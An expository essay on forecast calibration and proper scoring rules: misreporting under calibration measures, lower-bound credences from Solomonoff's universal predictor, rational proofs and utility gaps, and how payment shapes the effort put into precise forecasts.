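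V'yugin proves that a forecaster using a fixed grid cannot reduce the error to zero. In his proof, an opponent chooses the weather knowing the forecaster's probabilities for each possible report, but not the report itself. If the forecaster is more likely than not to report a number above 0.5, the opponent keeps the day dry, and otherwise the opponent makes it rain. Each day's outcome minus the forecast is added to the low group if the forecast is at most 0.5, and to the high group otherwise. The expected amounts added to the two groups each day differ by at least half the gap between the nearest grid points on either side of 0.5. This difference is at least 0.5Δ, so in the long run the error in one of the groups, averaged over all days, keeps returning to at least about 0.25Δ.

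For a grid of whole percentages, the opponent can therefore force an error of 0.0025, while Kakade and Foster's method keeps it to 0.01. To bring the error to zero, the forecaster must keep adding digits as the run gets longer, just as the forecaster with credence 1/√2 must to keep its total extra loss finite. On this view, a forecaster may round on any given day but may not permanently limit the number of digits.

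### Calibration measures that reward misreporting

Paying forecasters for good calibration may give them a reason to lie. In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every outcome, given what has happened so far. They find that under the usual calibration measures, reporting those probabilities can lead to an expected penalty far above the lowest the forecaster could achieve.

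Their simplest example has outcomes in blocks of three. The first outcome in each block is a fair coin toss, the second is always 0 and the third is always 1. An honest forecaster reports 0.5, 0 and 1. Over 1,000 blocks, the number of 1s among the coin tosses will typically differ from 500 by a dozen or so, and the forecaster is penalized for that bad luck.

A strategic forecaster can avoid the penalty. Like the honest forecaster, it reports 0.5 for the coin toss. If the toss gives a 1, it reports 0.5 again for the second outcome, which it knows will be 0. If the toss gives a 0, it reports 0.5 for the third outcome, which it knows will be 1. Every block then contains two forecasts of 0.5, one followed by a 1 and the other by a 0, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated even though it lies once per block. Under the Brier score, it loses 0.5 per block, while the honest forecaster loses 0.25.

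Proper scores have a different drawback as measures of calibration. Even a forecaster who reports the exact chance of every coin toss accumulates Brier loss in proportion to the number of tosses, so a large total does not show that the forecasts were miscalibrated. Haghtalab and colleagues wanted a measure that stays small for correct forecasts, grows large for wrong ones, and gives little reward for lying.

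They start from the *smooth calibration error*, which judges nearby forecasts together. It is the largest value of

f(p₁)(x₁ − p₁) + f(p₂)(x₂ − p₂) + ...

over all functions f that stay between −1 and 1 and never have a slope steeper than 1, where pₜ is the forecast and xₜ the outcome at step t. Their own measure includes each step with probability one half, calculates the smooth calibration error for the included steps, and averages the result over all possible selections. The strategic forecaster can no longer cancel an earlier error reliably, because the scorer may include the error and leave out the step meant to offset it.

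In the example with 1,000 blocks, this removes the advantage of lying. The honest forecaster has 1,000 errors of one half, with random signs, and the scorer includes each with probability one half. The strategic forecaster has 2,000 such errors, which cancel exactly only if the scorer includes all of them. In both cases, the sum of the included errors has a standard deviation of √125, or about 11, and the expected penalty is about 9.

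Haghtalab and colleagues prove that under their measure an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest that any strategy could achieve, so a forecaster may still gain something by lying. In 2025 Jason Hartline, Lunjia Hu and Yifan Wu described a calibration measure that is exactly truthful when the forecaster submits all the forecasts as a batch rather than one after another.

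A questioner can avoid the problem by paying for the original forecasts with a proper score and correcting their calibration separately. *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor* (Hu, Tian and Yang, 2026) gives a method for making this correction when outcomes arrive one at a time and may follow any pattern. The method replaces each original forecast with a new one before the outcome is known. It reduces the expected calibration error to ε while raising the average Brier loss by at most ε², in a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε³. Earlier methods needed 1/ε⁴ or more.

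Hu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate. Calibration alone takes fewer rounds. Yuval Dagan and colleagues improved on the 1/ε³ rate, which had been the best known for nearly 30 years, but their method does not have to preserve the accuracy of an existing forecaster. For a calibration error of 0.01 and an extra Brier loss of at most 0.0001, the correction takes on the order of a million forecasts in the worst case, so a questioner with only a few hundred cannot rely on this guarantee.

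## What an honest report is when only lower bounds can be computed

Rounding suits an agent that can bound its own error. An agent that can only raise a lower bound cannot do this, and the three views differ on what it should report. It can convert its lower bounds into a single number, report the range they leave open, or publish provisional numbers and rely on later ones to improve.

The standard example of such a belief is the universal predictor, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964. It forecasts a sequence of 0s and 1s as if a program written by coin tosses were producing it. The probability of a given beginning x is

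M(x) = the sum of 1/2^|p| over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where |p| is the number of digits in p. Short programs carry the most weight, so sequences with simple descriptions get higher probabilities. Leike and Hutter recount why theorists hold this predictor in such esteem. If any computable process generates the data, its forecasts converge to the correct probabilities. If a forecaster who knew the process would make E errors, the predictor's expected number of errors exceeds E by at most a fixed multiple of √E.

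Some programs write a few symbols and then nothing more. A program that writes a 0 and then runs forever without writing anything else contributes to M(0) but not to M(00) or M(01), so M(0) is larger than M(00) + M(01). Such an assignment is called a *semimeasure*. It gives the empty sequence at most 1, and it gives each beginning at least as much as its one-symbol continuations combined. The shortfall is the *missing probability*. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) point out in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the predictor cannot leave out the programs that stop writing, because no algorithm can identify them.

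### Why the missing probability matters

Suppose an agent can compute rising lower bounds on its probabilities for "yes" and "no" and knows that their limits add up to exactly one. If the bounds are now 0.55 and 0.40, the probability of "yes" is between 0.55 and 0.60, because "no" has at least 0.40. The width of this range is one minus the sum of the bounds, and it shrinks to zero as the bounds approach their limits. To know both probabilities within 0.01, the agent waits until the bounds add up to at least 0.99. Both probabilities are therefore computable, and the agent can round them like any other computable values.

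The same argument works for any finite number of outcomes and any total that the agent knows. If it knew that the limits added up to 0.8, it could stop when the floors added up to 0.79. It cannot do this when it doesn't know the total. If the floors add up to 0.8, the agent cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.2 belongs to slow programs that will still produce a symbol.

Solomonoff suggested removing the shortfall by *normalisation*, which divides the values for the possible next symbols by their sum. However, computable, rising lower bounds cannot converge to the normalised values. Because these values add up to one, such bounds would make them computable, and Leike and Hutter prove that they are not.

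Their proof is by contradiction. Suppose a program could compute the forecasts, normalised or not. A second program could then use them to write a sequence, always choosing a symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 0.6. (Leike and Hutter use one half, but 0.6 avoids settling ties.) After 136 symbols, the predictor gives this sequence a probability of at most 0.6^136, which is less than 1/2^100. But if the second program is 100 digits long, its own weight guarantees the sequence a probability of at least 1/2^100, however long the sequence grows. If the program is longer, the same contradiction appears after more symbols.

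Leike and Hutter also consider a version that counts only programs that write forever. This is even harder, because the agent would have to know which programs those are.

| Version of the predictor | Probability of a beginning | Probability of the next symbol |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Lower semicomputable | Limit computable |
| Normalised | Limit computable | Limit computable |
| Only programs that write for ever | Not even limit computable | Not even limit computable |

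They prove that no entry in the first two rows can be improved. For the last row, they prove the negative results for particular choices of programming language.

Forecasting requires the right-hand column, where even the original predictor has no computable lower bounds that converge. Leike (2016) gives a short proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* and credits it to Tom Sterkenburg. Suppose such bounds existed. A program could search for a run of 1s after which the lower bound for another 1 exceeds 0.4, write that run, add a 0, and repeat. The search always succeeds because the predictor gives another 1 a high probability after enough 1s. Each added 0 then has a probability of at most 0.6. This is a contradiction, because a program wrote the whole sequence and the predictor's probability for each symbol that actually comes must therefore approach 1.

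### A report that does better whatever happens

Suppose an agent has lower bounds of 0.5 for "yes" and 0.3 for "no" on a question that must have one of those answers. The table gives the losses from reporting these bounds and from two other reports, in each of which the probabilities add up to one.

| Report for yes, no | Summed Brier loss if yes | Summed Brier loss if no | Log loss if yes | Log loss if no |
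| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 0.625, 0.375 | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.98 |

Reporting (0.6, 0.4) beats reporting the raw values under both scores, whichever answer is right. The agent can see this without trusting any probability, so it has a reason not to report its raw values even if it has no idea how the missing 0.2 will turn out.

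Bruno de Finetti explained the Brier case with a picture, which Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane describe in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. The horizontal axis is the report for "yes" and the vertical axis is the report for "no". The outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the summed Brier loss is the squared distance from the report to the outcome that occurs. Reports that add up to one lie on the line through both outcomes. The nearest point on that line to (0.5, 0.3) is (0.6, 0.4), and by Pythagoras's theorem, moving there reduces the squared distance to each outcome by 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. With n outcomes, the corresponding move adds an equal share of the missing probability to each outcome's report.

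The *dominance theorem* extends this to other scores. It applies to scores that are continuous and strictly proper in a wide sense, meaning that an agent whose credences are probabilities expects every other report to have a higher loss, including reports that don't add up to one. Under such a score, for every report that breaks the laws of probability, some report that obeys them has a lower loss whatever happens. No report that obeys the laws can be beaten in this way. Predd and colleagues proved the theorem in 2009 for scores that add up separate losses for each event, and Pettigrew (2022) dropped that restriction in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity*. According to Pruss, in *The Dialectics of Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, Pettigrew's proof had a flaw, but correct proofs now exist.

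It matters whether the score is continuous. Schervish and colleagues show that under some discontinuous strictly proper scores, no single lawful report beats a given unlawful one, although a random choice among reports can.

The ordinary log score is not strictly proper in the wide sense, because an agent could report 1 for both answers and lose nothing. A questioner who uses it must reject reports that don't add up to one. Pettigrew lists a variant that removes this problem by adding the sum of the reports to the loss.

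The better report also depends on the score. Under the summed Brier score, the lawful reports that beat (0.5, 0.3) whatever happens give "yes" a probability between about 0.588 and 0.608. Under Pettigrew's variant of the log score, the range is about 0.611 to 0.634. These ranges do not overlap, so an agent that doesn't know which of the two scores will be used has no lawful report that is certain to improve on its floors.

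### The complaint that proper scores reward lying

The philosopher John Norton objects to scores with this property. Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, considers someone whose credences really are 0.5 and 0.3 and who uses them as weights, minimising

0.5 × (loss if yes) + 0.3 × (loss if no).

Dividing both weights by 0.8 turns them into the probabilities 0.625 and 0.375 without changing which report is best. Any strictly proper score therefore makes these probabilities the best report. Norton writes that the Brier score "rewards subjects for lying and saying that their credences are probabilities".

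Norton accepts that this is harmless when the questioner already knows that the credences are probabilities. Norton is criticizing philosophers, sometimes called accuracy theorists, who use the dominance theorem to argue that rational credences must be probabilities. Norton thinks they assume this conclusion when they choose their score.

*Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (Norton, 2017), an earlier draft of the chapter, supports this by replacing the squares in the Brier score with other powers. With three or more outcomes, the result fails even for an exponent of 1.99 or 2.01. Norton's formula implies that with three outcomes and an exponent of 1.5, three equal reports of 0.2 score better than any other three equal reports, whichever outcome occurs. These reports add up to only 0.6, so this score favours leaving some probability unassigned.

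The accuracy theorists can reply that this score fails for ordinary beliefs. Someone who gives each of three outcomes a probability of one third would also have to report 0.2 for each. James Joyce argues that such beliefs are sometimes plainly reasonable, as with a fair die, and that a measure of accuracy should not make a reasonable believer expect some other credence to be more accurate than their own. Campbell-Moore and Levinstein add, in *Strict Propriety is Weak*, that this modest demand implies strict propriety if the score also adds up separate losses for each proposition and always rewards moving a credence towards the truth.

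Norton answers that the demand applies only to probabilities. Nobody asks a reasonable believer with credences of 0.5 and 0.3 to expect to do best by keeping them. Norton doubts that asking this would make sense, because a weighted sum whose weights add up to 0.8 is not an expected value. If both answers led to a loss of 1, the sum would be 0.8 rather than 1.

Pruss supplies a substitute. The agent starts from the worse of two payoffs and adds the difference between them, multiplied by its credence in the better outcome. A certain payoff of 1 is then worth 1, a ticket that pays 1 for "yes" is worth 0.5, and a ticket that pays 1 for "no" is worth 0.3. With a way to value options in hand, Pruss shows that four claims cannot all be true:

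- An agent prefers any option that is better whatever happens.
- Some credences that are not probabilities are rational.
- No rational credence, by its own way of valuing options, favours a different one.
- Every credence that is not a probability loses to some probability whatever happens.

By the fourth claim, a rational credence of the kind described in the second would lose to a probability. By the first, an agent with that credence would prefer the probability, which violates the third. Accuracy theorists reject the second claim. Their opponents can reject the fourth, and Pruss proves that some nontrivial scores satisfy the third claim for a large class of credences that are not probabilities. He concludes that the accuracy arguments provide some evidence that credences should be probabilities, but not much.

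Norton's charge of lying has less force against an agent that hasn't finished calculating. Its 0.5 and 0.3 are the lower bounds it has computed so far, and it need not regard them as its opinion. Before it starts, both bounds are zero, but that doesn't mean it gives both answers zero probability. Norton's point does show, however, that a strictly proper score of this kind won't elicit the raw lower bounds.

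### Three readings of the missing 0.2

What the agent should report instead depends on what the missing probability represents. Wyeth and Hutter distinguish three possibilities.

| Reading of the missing 0.2 | Honest report | Effect of further computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A defect of the method | 0.625 for yes, 0.375 for no | Either number may rise or fall |
| A real chance that no answer comes | 0.5 for yes, 0.3 for no, 0.2 for neither | The first two can only rise and the third can only fall |
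| Ignorance | Between 0.5 and 0.7 for yes | The interval can only narrow |

If the missing probability is a defect, the agent should ignore the programs that have produced nothing and rescale the rest. This suits the first view because it yields a number the agent can round, and it suits the third because the agent can revise that number later. Leike and Hutter note that the normalised predictor forecasts as well as the original. But Wyeth and Hutter know of no canonical way to divide the missing probability. Rescaling gives "yes" 0.625, while splitting the missing probability equally gives it 0.6. Neither method comes with a guarantee, and a rescaled value can fall while both lower bounds rise.

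On the second reading, the sequence may end. Wyeth and Hutter prove that a semimeasure whose total is one at the start corresponds to exactly one probability distribution over finite and infinite sequences, in which the missing probability at each point is the chance of ending there. The agent then has three outcomes whose probabilities add to one, so a strictly proper score makes (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) the best report, and the dominance theorem is no longer an objection to it.

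The questioner can use such a score only if they can observe that no answer came. A program that will never answer looks the same as a slow one, so the third outcome needs a deadline, such as "no answer by Friday", and the agent's probabilities must refer to that deadline too. If the questioner instead cancels the payment when no answer comes, the expected loss is Norton's weighted sum, and the best report is 0.625. This report is honest, because it is the correct probability of "yes" given that there is an answer. But a question such as whether it will rain tomorrow is bound to get one of the two answers, so it makes little sense to read the missing probability as the chance of no answer. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument for this reading even for agents, where researchers have taken the missing probability to be the agent's chance of dying.

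On the ignorance reading, the missing 0.2 could be split between the two answers in any proportion. The agent's belief is then the credal set of all distributions that give "yes" at least 0.5 and "no" at least 0.3, so the honest report for "yes" is the interval from 0.5 to 0.7. Later lower bounds can only shrink this interval, so the agent never has to withdraw it. This is therefore the strongest case for the second view, although no continuous, real-valued score is strictly proper for intervals.

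An agent with this belief can make decisions using the *Choquet integral*, which Wyeth and Hutter study. For these beliefs, it equals the lowest expected value over the credal set, and with two outcomes it is the same calculation as Pruss's. An agent that uses it is following the worst-case rule Γ-Maximin, so it reports 0.5 under the Brier score. The best number to report for "yes" can therefore be 0.5, 0.6 or 0.625, depending on how the agent handles the gap.

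Pessimism has a computational advantage. If every payoff is at least zero, the agent can use its lower bounds to approach the pessimistic value of a bet from below. If it instead treats the missing probability as a chance of ending, it may be unable to approach the bet's value this way. Wyeth and Hutter concede that ignorance alone does not justify pessimism, and they leave finding a better-founded normalisation as an open problem.

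The interval is much less useful once the predictor has seen some data. Suppose it has seen twenty symbols. Its lower bound on the probability of that sequence is one in a million, its lower bound for the same sequence followed by a 1 is half that, and 0.1 of the total probability is still unaccounted for. The natural estimate for a 1 is 0.5. But all of the missing 0.1 might belong to the sequence followed by a 0, so the guaranteed lower bound for a 1 is only about 0.000005. By the same reasoning, the upper bound is almost 1. The predictor can honestly guarantee only that the probability lies between these bounds, which is far less informative than a provisional estimate of 0.5.

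### Thresholds that the agent can confirm but not rule out

A questioner might avoid making the agent choose a number by asking only whether the probability is above some threshold t. If the probability is lower semicomputable and above t, the agent's lower bound will eventually pass t, and the agent can then answer "yes". Until that happens, the agent cannot tell whether the bound will ever pass t, so it cannot conclude that the answer is "no", however long it waits.

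A lower bound on the probability of the opposite answer helps a little. If "no" has probability at least 0.3, then "yes" has at most 0.7, which rules out every threshold from 0.7 upwards. This doesn't help with the probability that a program written by coin tosses ever stops, because if a program runs forever, the agent never reaches a point where it can add that program's probability to the lower bound for "no".

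With lower bounds of 0.5 for the event and 0.3 for its complement, farmers whose thresholds lie between 0.5 and 0.7 get no answer but still have to act. If they treat "not confirmed" as "no", they act exactly as they would on a report of 0.5, so a threshold question with a deadline leads to the same decisions as reporting the pessimistic number.

Leike describes a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that always answers questions about whether a program will output a 1 with probability above t. If the program outputs a 1 with probability 0.5, a 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, the oracle must answer "yes" when t is below 0.5 and "no" when t is above 0.7. In between, it may give either answer or choose at random. A program can find where the answers switch by repeatedly halving the range, which gives a number between 0.5 and 0.7. These numbers behave like ordinary probabilities,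 and programs that consult the same oracle assign the missing probability consistently. Leike proves that one such oracle is limit computable. However, the oracle's number is a convention and contains no information about how the missing probability would turn out.

### Reporting dated lower bounds

The agent could instead report what it has established and when, such as "at least 0.50 on 1 March, at least 0.58 on 1 June". For the coin-toss program, it can attach the list of programs that have stopped, and the questioner can rerun them and add up their weights. The questioner can pay a fixed amount for each threshold the agent confirms, with more for earlier confirmation. The agent gains nothing by hiding a result and cannot invent one, and the questioner can pay it without waiting for the event.

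The agent must give evidence for its lower bound along with the report. If the questioner paid for high bounds without checking them, the agent could falsely claim "at least 0.9", and no general method would show that the claim was false. Predictive complexity has the same asymmetry, since a judge can prove that a forecaster failed but not that it succeeded.

This format elicits only what an agent has computed so far, which is less than what it believes. Two agents may both certify 0.58 while one expects the total to settle near 0.59 and the other near 0.8. Both would receive the same payment, and a reader couldn't tell that their expectations differ. The format also works poorly for a predictor in the middle of a sequence, where the certified lower bound may be 0.000005 while the sensible forecast is 0.5.

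If the event will be observed, a questioner can ask for both a certified lower bound and a best estimate, and pay for each separately. The questioner pays for the bound when checking the evidence for it, and pays for the estimate according to a strictly proper score once the outcome is known. An agent could then report "at least 0.58, probably about 0.65" without either payment giving it a reason to distort the other number.

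## Whether the reward for another digit covers the cost of computing it

An agent with a computable credence can always work out another digit, but the work takes time and may cost money. Strict propriety guarantees only that reporting the exact credence gives the lowest expected loss. It sets no minimum on how much the agent gains from reporting a closer approximation, so the gain may not justify the work.

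In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage posed this problem using the example of someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. The laws of probability give every provable statement a probability of one, so a bettor who obeyed them fully would have to know the digit before betting, even if computing it cost more than the bet could win. The philosopher Ian Hacking replied the same year that a realistic theory should let people be unsure of things they haven't yet worked out. It may be reasonable for the bettor not to pay for the computation.

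The Brier score determines the most a bettor should pay to compute another digit. Suppose the bettor's credence that the digit is a 7 is 0.1, and each unit of Brier loss costs $10. Reporting 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09, or 90 cents, and a bettor who knew the digit would lose nothing. Computing the digit is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than 90 cents.

### Paying for an exact count

Azar and Micali (2012), in *Rational Proofs*, use a scoring rule to buy the answer to a hard mathematical problem. Take a logical formula with n variables, each of which can be true or false, so that there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. A powerful "prover" can count the assignments that make the formula true. A much weaker "verifier" can test any one assignment but cannot count them all. They proceed as follows:

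1. The prover states a count, y.
2. The verifier picks one assignment at random and tests whether it makes the formula true.
3. The verifier treats y/2ⁿ as a forecast of that test and pays the prover 2 − 2(1 − y/2ⁿ)² if the formula came out true, or 2 − 2(y/2ⁿ)² if it came out false.

The payment is 2 minus twice the Brier loss. If the true count is m, a random assignment satisfies the formula with probability m/2ⁿ, so the prover expects to earn most by stating m. The verifier obtains the count after a single test. It receives no proof and cannot check the number, so it relies entirely on the prover's ability and self-interest.

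For example, the formula "(A or B) and C" is true under three of its eight assignments. A prover that answers 3 earns 1.53 on average, and one that answers 4 earns 1.50.

If the prover's count is off by d, its forecast is off by d/2ⁿ and its expected payment falls by

2(d/2ⁿ)².

An error of one assignment lowers the expected reward by about 0.03 when there are three variables. With twenty variables there are 1,048,576 assignments, and the same error lowers it by about 1.8 × 10⁻¹².

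A prover that does no work can answer that half the assignments satisfy the formula and collect 1.5 for certain. The maximum payment is 2, so counting can add at most 0.5. If the prover tests 10,000 random assignments and reports the fraction that satisfy the formula, its expected payment is at most 0.00005 less than it would get for the exact count. Testing every assignment would recover that difference but take about a hundred times as much work. Azar and Micali's result doesn't depend on this comparison, because their prover has unlimited computing power at no cost.

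### The utility gap

*Efficient Rational Proofs with Strong Utility-Gap Guarantees* (Chen, McCauley and Singh, 2018) considers "lazy" provers, which won't bother to give the correct answer for a tiny increase in pay. It measures a protocol's strength by its *utility gap*. If payments run from 0 to 1, a protocol has a utility gap of u when any prover that gives a wrong answer expects to lose more than 1/u, so a larger u means a weaker incentive.

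Halving the payments in the counting protocol puts them on this scale, and an error of d assignments then lowers the expected payment by (d/2ⁿ)². The smallest error lowers it by 1/4ⁿ, so with twenty variables u is about 1.1 trillion. A prover that ignores expected losses below one millionth could be wrong by as many as 1,048 assignments.

Whether that matters depends on what the verifier wants to know. If it wants the probability that a random assignment satisfies the formula, the answer is still within 0.001, which is close enough if a rounded number will do. But Azar and Micali also use the protocol to decide whether at least half of the assignments satisfy the formula. If exactly half do, a count that is one too low gives the wrong answer, and the prover loses almost nothing by reporting it.

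A questioner does not have to impose a large penalty for every inaccuracy. *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015) requires a significant loss only when the provers mislead the verifier about the final answer, and lets them lose little for other incorrect messages. Azar and Micali had earlier required a significant loss for every deviation, but their own protocol did not meet that standard.

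Some protocols achieve small utility gaps, but for a narrower range of questions. Chen and colleagues study one-round protocols whose verifier has very little memory and uses few random bits. They prove that protocols with a gap of u can answer exactly the questions that a fast computer could answer with roughly u simultaneous queries to a device that can tell whether a puzzle has a solution. Even a constant gap is enough for many practical optimisation problems. A verifier that needs a stronger incentive than this model allows has to ask an easier question or pay more.

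### When to stop computing

Suppose an agent has narrowed its credence to an interval of width w and would report the midpoint. Computing another binary digit halves the interval and takes effort equivalent to a Brier loss of c. Either digit moves the midpoint by w/4.

Neyman explains that the value of new information, in expected score, is the misreporting loss the agent would suffer if it learned the information and still gave its old report. Under the Brier score, this is the squared distance between the two midpoints, so the next digit is worth

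(w/4)² = w²/16.

The agent should compute it if w²/16 is greater than c, which means that w is greater than 4√c. After k digits the interval has width 1/2ᵏ, so digit k + 1 is worth 1/4^(k+2). If each digit costs 0.00001, the agent should stop after seven:

| Digit | Interval width before computing it | Expected gain | Worth the cost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.0625 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.00098 | Yes |
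| 6 | 0.031 | 0.000061 | Yes |
| 7 | 0.016 | 0.000015 | Yes |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 0.0000038 | No |

An agent with credence 1/√2 would then know that its credence lies between about 0.7031 and 0.7109, and would report the midpoint, 0.70703125. This is within 0.0001 of the true value only by luck, since the typical error for an interval of that width is about 0.002. The agent has no reason to compute more digits later, because each further digit is worth a quarter as much as the one before. If later digits also take more computation, as they often do, the agent should stop sooner.

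The rule works because every digit brings some improvement. It can fail for Savage's bettor if the calculation reveals nothing about the digit of π until it is finished. Halfway through, the credence is still 0.1, so a bettor who judged each step by its immediate gain would never start. Savage's bettor has to compare the cost of the whole calculation with the 90 cents it would save.

An agent that has only a rising lower bound can't apply the rule either, because it doesn't know w.

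### Paying more

If the questioner multiplies the payment by K, the agent continues as long as K/4^(k+2) is greater than c. Each extra binary digit therefore requires four times the payment, and each extra decimal digit requires a hundred times the payment. To get from two reliable decimal places to six, the questioner must pay 100 million times as much. No finite payment would induce the agent to compute every digit of 1/√2.

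The same arithmetic applies to the utility gap. Chen and colleagues note that with a budget of B instead of 1, a prover that gives a wrong answer loses at least B/u. In the twenty-variable example, the verifier would need a budget of about $1.1 trillion for an error of one assignment to cost the prover a dollar. It would also have to pay about three quarters of that to a prover that did no work and answered "half of them". Subtracting a fixed fee would offset this payment without changing any incentive, but the prover would then owe money after some outcomes.

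Very high payments may also be wasteful. If the agent's payment matches the combined losses of the people who will use its report, such as the farmers, another digit is worth as much to the agent as it is to them. The agent then stops where they would want it to if they had to bear the same computing costs. Paying it to go further makes sense only if precision has some value beyond its use in their decisions.

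### Which rule buys the most precision

Questioners can also change the shape of the scoring rule. Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg (2020), in *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision*, compare proper rules by how much effort they induce for the same average pay. In their model, a coin has an unknown chance p of landing heads, and every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. An expert has to forecast one toss, but can first toss the coin as often as they like, at a cost of c per toss. After n tosses with k heads, their credence in heads is (k + 1)/(n + 2). These earlier tosses might stand for runs of a weather simulation, or for people paid to say which of two advertisements they would click.

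Each toss moves the credence by an amount of order 1/n, so the value of a toss falls as 1/n². Let w(t) again be the weight that the scoring rule gives to decisions with threshold t. The next toss is then worth about

p(1 − p)w(p)/(2n²),

and this falls below c after about

n = √(p(1 − p)w(p)/(2c))

tosses. Under the ordinary Brier score, w is 2. If p is 1/√2 and a toss costs 0.00001, the expert stops after about 144 tosses, with a typical error of about 0.04. For the same price per step, the agent that computed digits got its typical error down to 0.002 in seven steps.

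Tossing is so much less efficient because the error shrinks only as 1/√n. Halving the error takes four times as many tosses, which the expert will make only if the payment is sixteen times as large. Quadrupling the payment is enough to get an agent that computes digits to halve its error.

Multiplying any proper rule by a large enough number would make it beat all the others. Noarov (2020), in *Will it Rain Tomorrow?*, points out that without some limit on pay there is therefore no best rule. Neyman and colleagues rescale every rule so that an expert who reports one half without tossing expects to earn 0, and an expert who knows p exactly earns 1 on average. They then define the *incentivization index* of a rule as

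∫ (t(1 − t)/w(t))^(1/4) dt, with t running from 0 to 1.

When c is small, the expert's average error is about 0.95 × c^(1/4) times this index, so a lower index is better. The result is exact only in the limit as c approaches zero, and it requires some technical conditions that the usual rules satisfy. Simulations by Neyman and colleagues suggest that the ranking is also a good guide when c is larger.

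The errors in the table below assume a cost of 0.00001 per toss. The last column gives the increase in pay that would reduce the expert's error to its level under the best rule. The spherical score, another well-known proper rule, pays q/√(q² + (1 − q)²), where q is the probability reported for what happened.

| Rule | Index | Average error | Extra pay needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best rule | 0.253 | 0.0135 | None |
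| Log score | 0.260 | 0.0139 | About 13% |
| Brier score | 0.279 | 0.0149 | About 50% |
| Spherical score | 0.296 | 0.0158 | About 90% |

For thresholds above one half, the weight of the best rule is proportional to

t^(1/5)/(1 − t)^(7/5),

and the weights below one half mirror it. The weight grows even faster towards the ends of the scale than that of the log score. Like the log score, the rule therefore has an infinite penalty for reporting 0 when the event happens. Weight near the ends is cheap for the questioner, because an expert earns anything from a threshold of 0.99 only if the credence turns out to be higher still, and few coins are that biased. In the rescaled rules, adding weight at a threshold t above one half raises the expert's average pay in proportion to (1 − t)².

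The ranking changes if the questioner cares more about large errors than small ones. Neyman and colleagues also find the best rule for minimising the average of any higher power of the error. The log score comes within 0.2% of the best possible result for the fourth power, and the Brier score comes within about 0.1% for the sixteenth. The rules differ fairly little even in the table, so a questioner who already uses one of them would usually gain more by making the expert's research cheaper than by switching rules.

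### Effort that comes in one piece

The best rule is quite different when the agent's only choice is whether to do the research. *Optimization of Scoring Rules* (2020) limits the size of the payments and finds that a "V-shaped" rule gives the strongest incentive. Under this rule, a graph of the agent's expected pay against its credence falls in a straight line to a minimum and then rises in another.

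In *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort*, Hartline, Shan and colleagues (2022) consider the simple case of an agent that starts with a credence of one half and can pay c for a chance r of learning the answer. The cheapest way to make the research worthwhile is to pay c/r for "I don't know", 2c/r for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one. Suppose the question is whether a remote digit of π is even, and an attempt to compute it costs $1 and succeeds half the time. The agent then gets $2 for "I don't know" and $4 for a correct answer. If it makes no attempt, it expects $2 whether it admits ignorance or guesses. If it makes the attempt, it expects $3 less the $1 cost, which is also $2, so the extra reward just covers the cost.

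The Brier score rewards learning the answer half as much as the V-shaped rule does. Suppose the questioner can pay at most 1 and pays 1 minus the Brier loss. An agent that knows nothing gets 0.75, so learning the answer adds 0.25. Under the V-shaped rule, the same agent expects 0.5, so learning the answer adds 0.5. Hartline and colleagues report that earlier work on V-shaped rules began after the Brier score gave students too little reason to put effort into grading one another's work.

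However, a V-shaped rule is not strictly proper, because it puts all its weight on a single threshold, as the zero–one loss does. A questioner who wants the digits of a credence therefore can't use the rule that best encourages a single block of research. V-shaped rules also aren't the best under every assumption. Hartline and colleagues describe a result by Chen and Yu, who look for the rule with the best guaranteed performance when the questioner doesn't know exactly what the agent could learn. For a large family of cases, that rule is the Brier score.

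### Whether stopping early is dishonest

An agent that stops after seven digits can argue that it was honest, since it was asked what it believed and gave its best estimate. Neyman and colleagues also distinguish truthfulness from precision. Given a coin of unknown bias p, an expert who never tosses it and reports one half is as truthful as one who tosses it forever and reports p, though the second report is more precise. On this view, a proper scoring rule already secures honesty, and anything the questioner pays for further digits is payment for research.

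Some questioners don't want people to research the question before answering. Noarov describes work by Elias Tsakas, who looks for scoring rules that discourage such research as much as possible. A pollster who wants to know what voters currently think would get a misleading answer if the payment led them to read about the subject first.

The objection is convincing for the expert with the coin, whose credence is one half before the first toss. It is less clearly right for an agent that hasn't finished computing 1/√2, because that depends on whether the agent's credence is the finished number or whatever it would bet on now. The stopping rule is the same in both cases, so a scoring rule can't show which description of the agent's credence is correct.

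The agent may not present an estimate as an exact answer. A prover that is asked for an exact count and replies "524,288" may have tested all 1,048,576 assignments, or may have tested none and guessed half. If the report format has no place for a margin of error, even an honest prover can't tell the verifier which it did. The verifier could ask for a margin of error along with the number, but the Brier payment depends only on the number, so it gives the prover no reason to state the margin truthfully.

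## How much information finer reports carry

An agent whose credence is 1/√2 knows that each new digit it computes brings its report closer to that credence. Someone forecasting an election can't be sure that a finer report is more accurate in this way. If they say 72% rather than 70%, the 2 may or may not reflect something they know.

A forecaster might report 70% because the form offered only multiples of ten, because they rounded 72% out of habit, or because they know too little to distinguish 70% from 72%. A form with more options helps only in the first case, and breaking the habit of rounding helps only if the forecaster knows something that the round number leaves out.

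### Taking precision away from human forecasters

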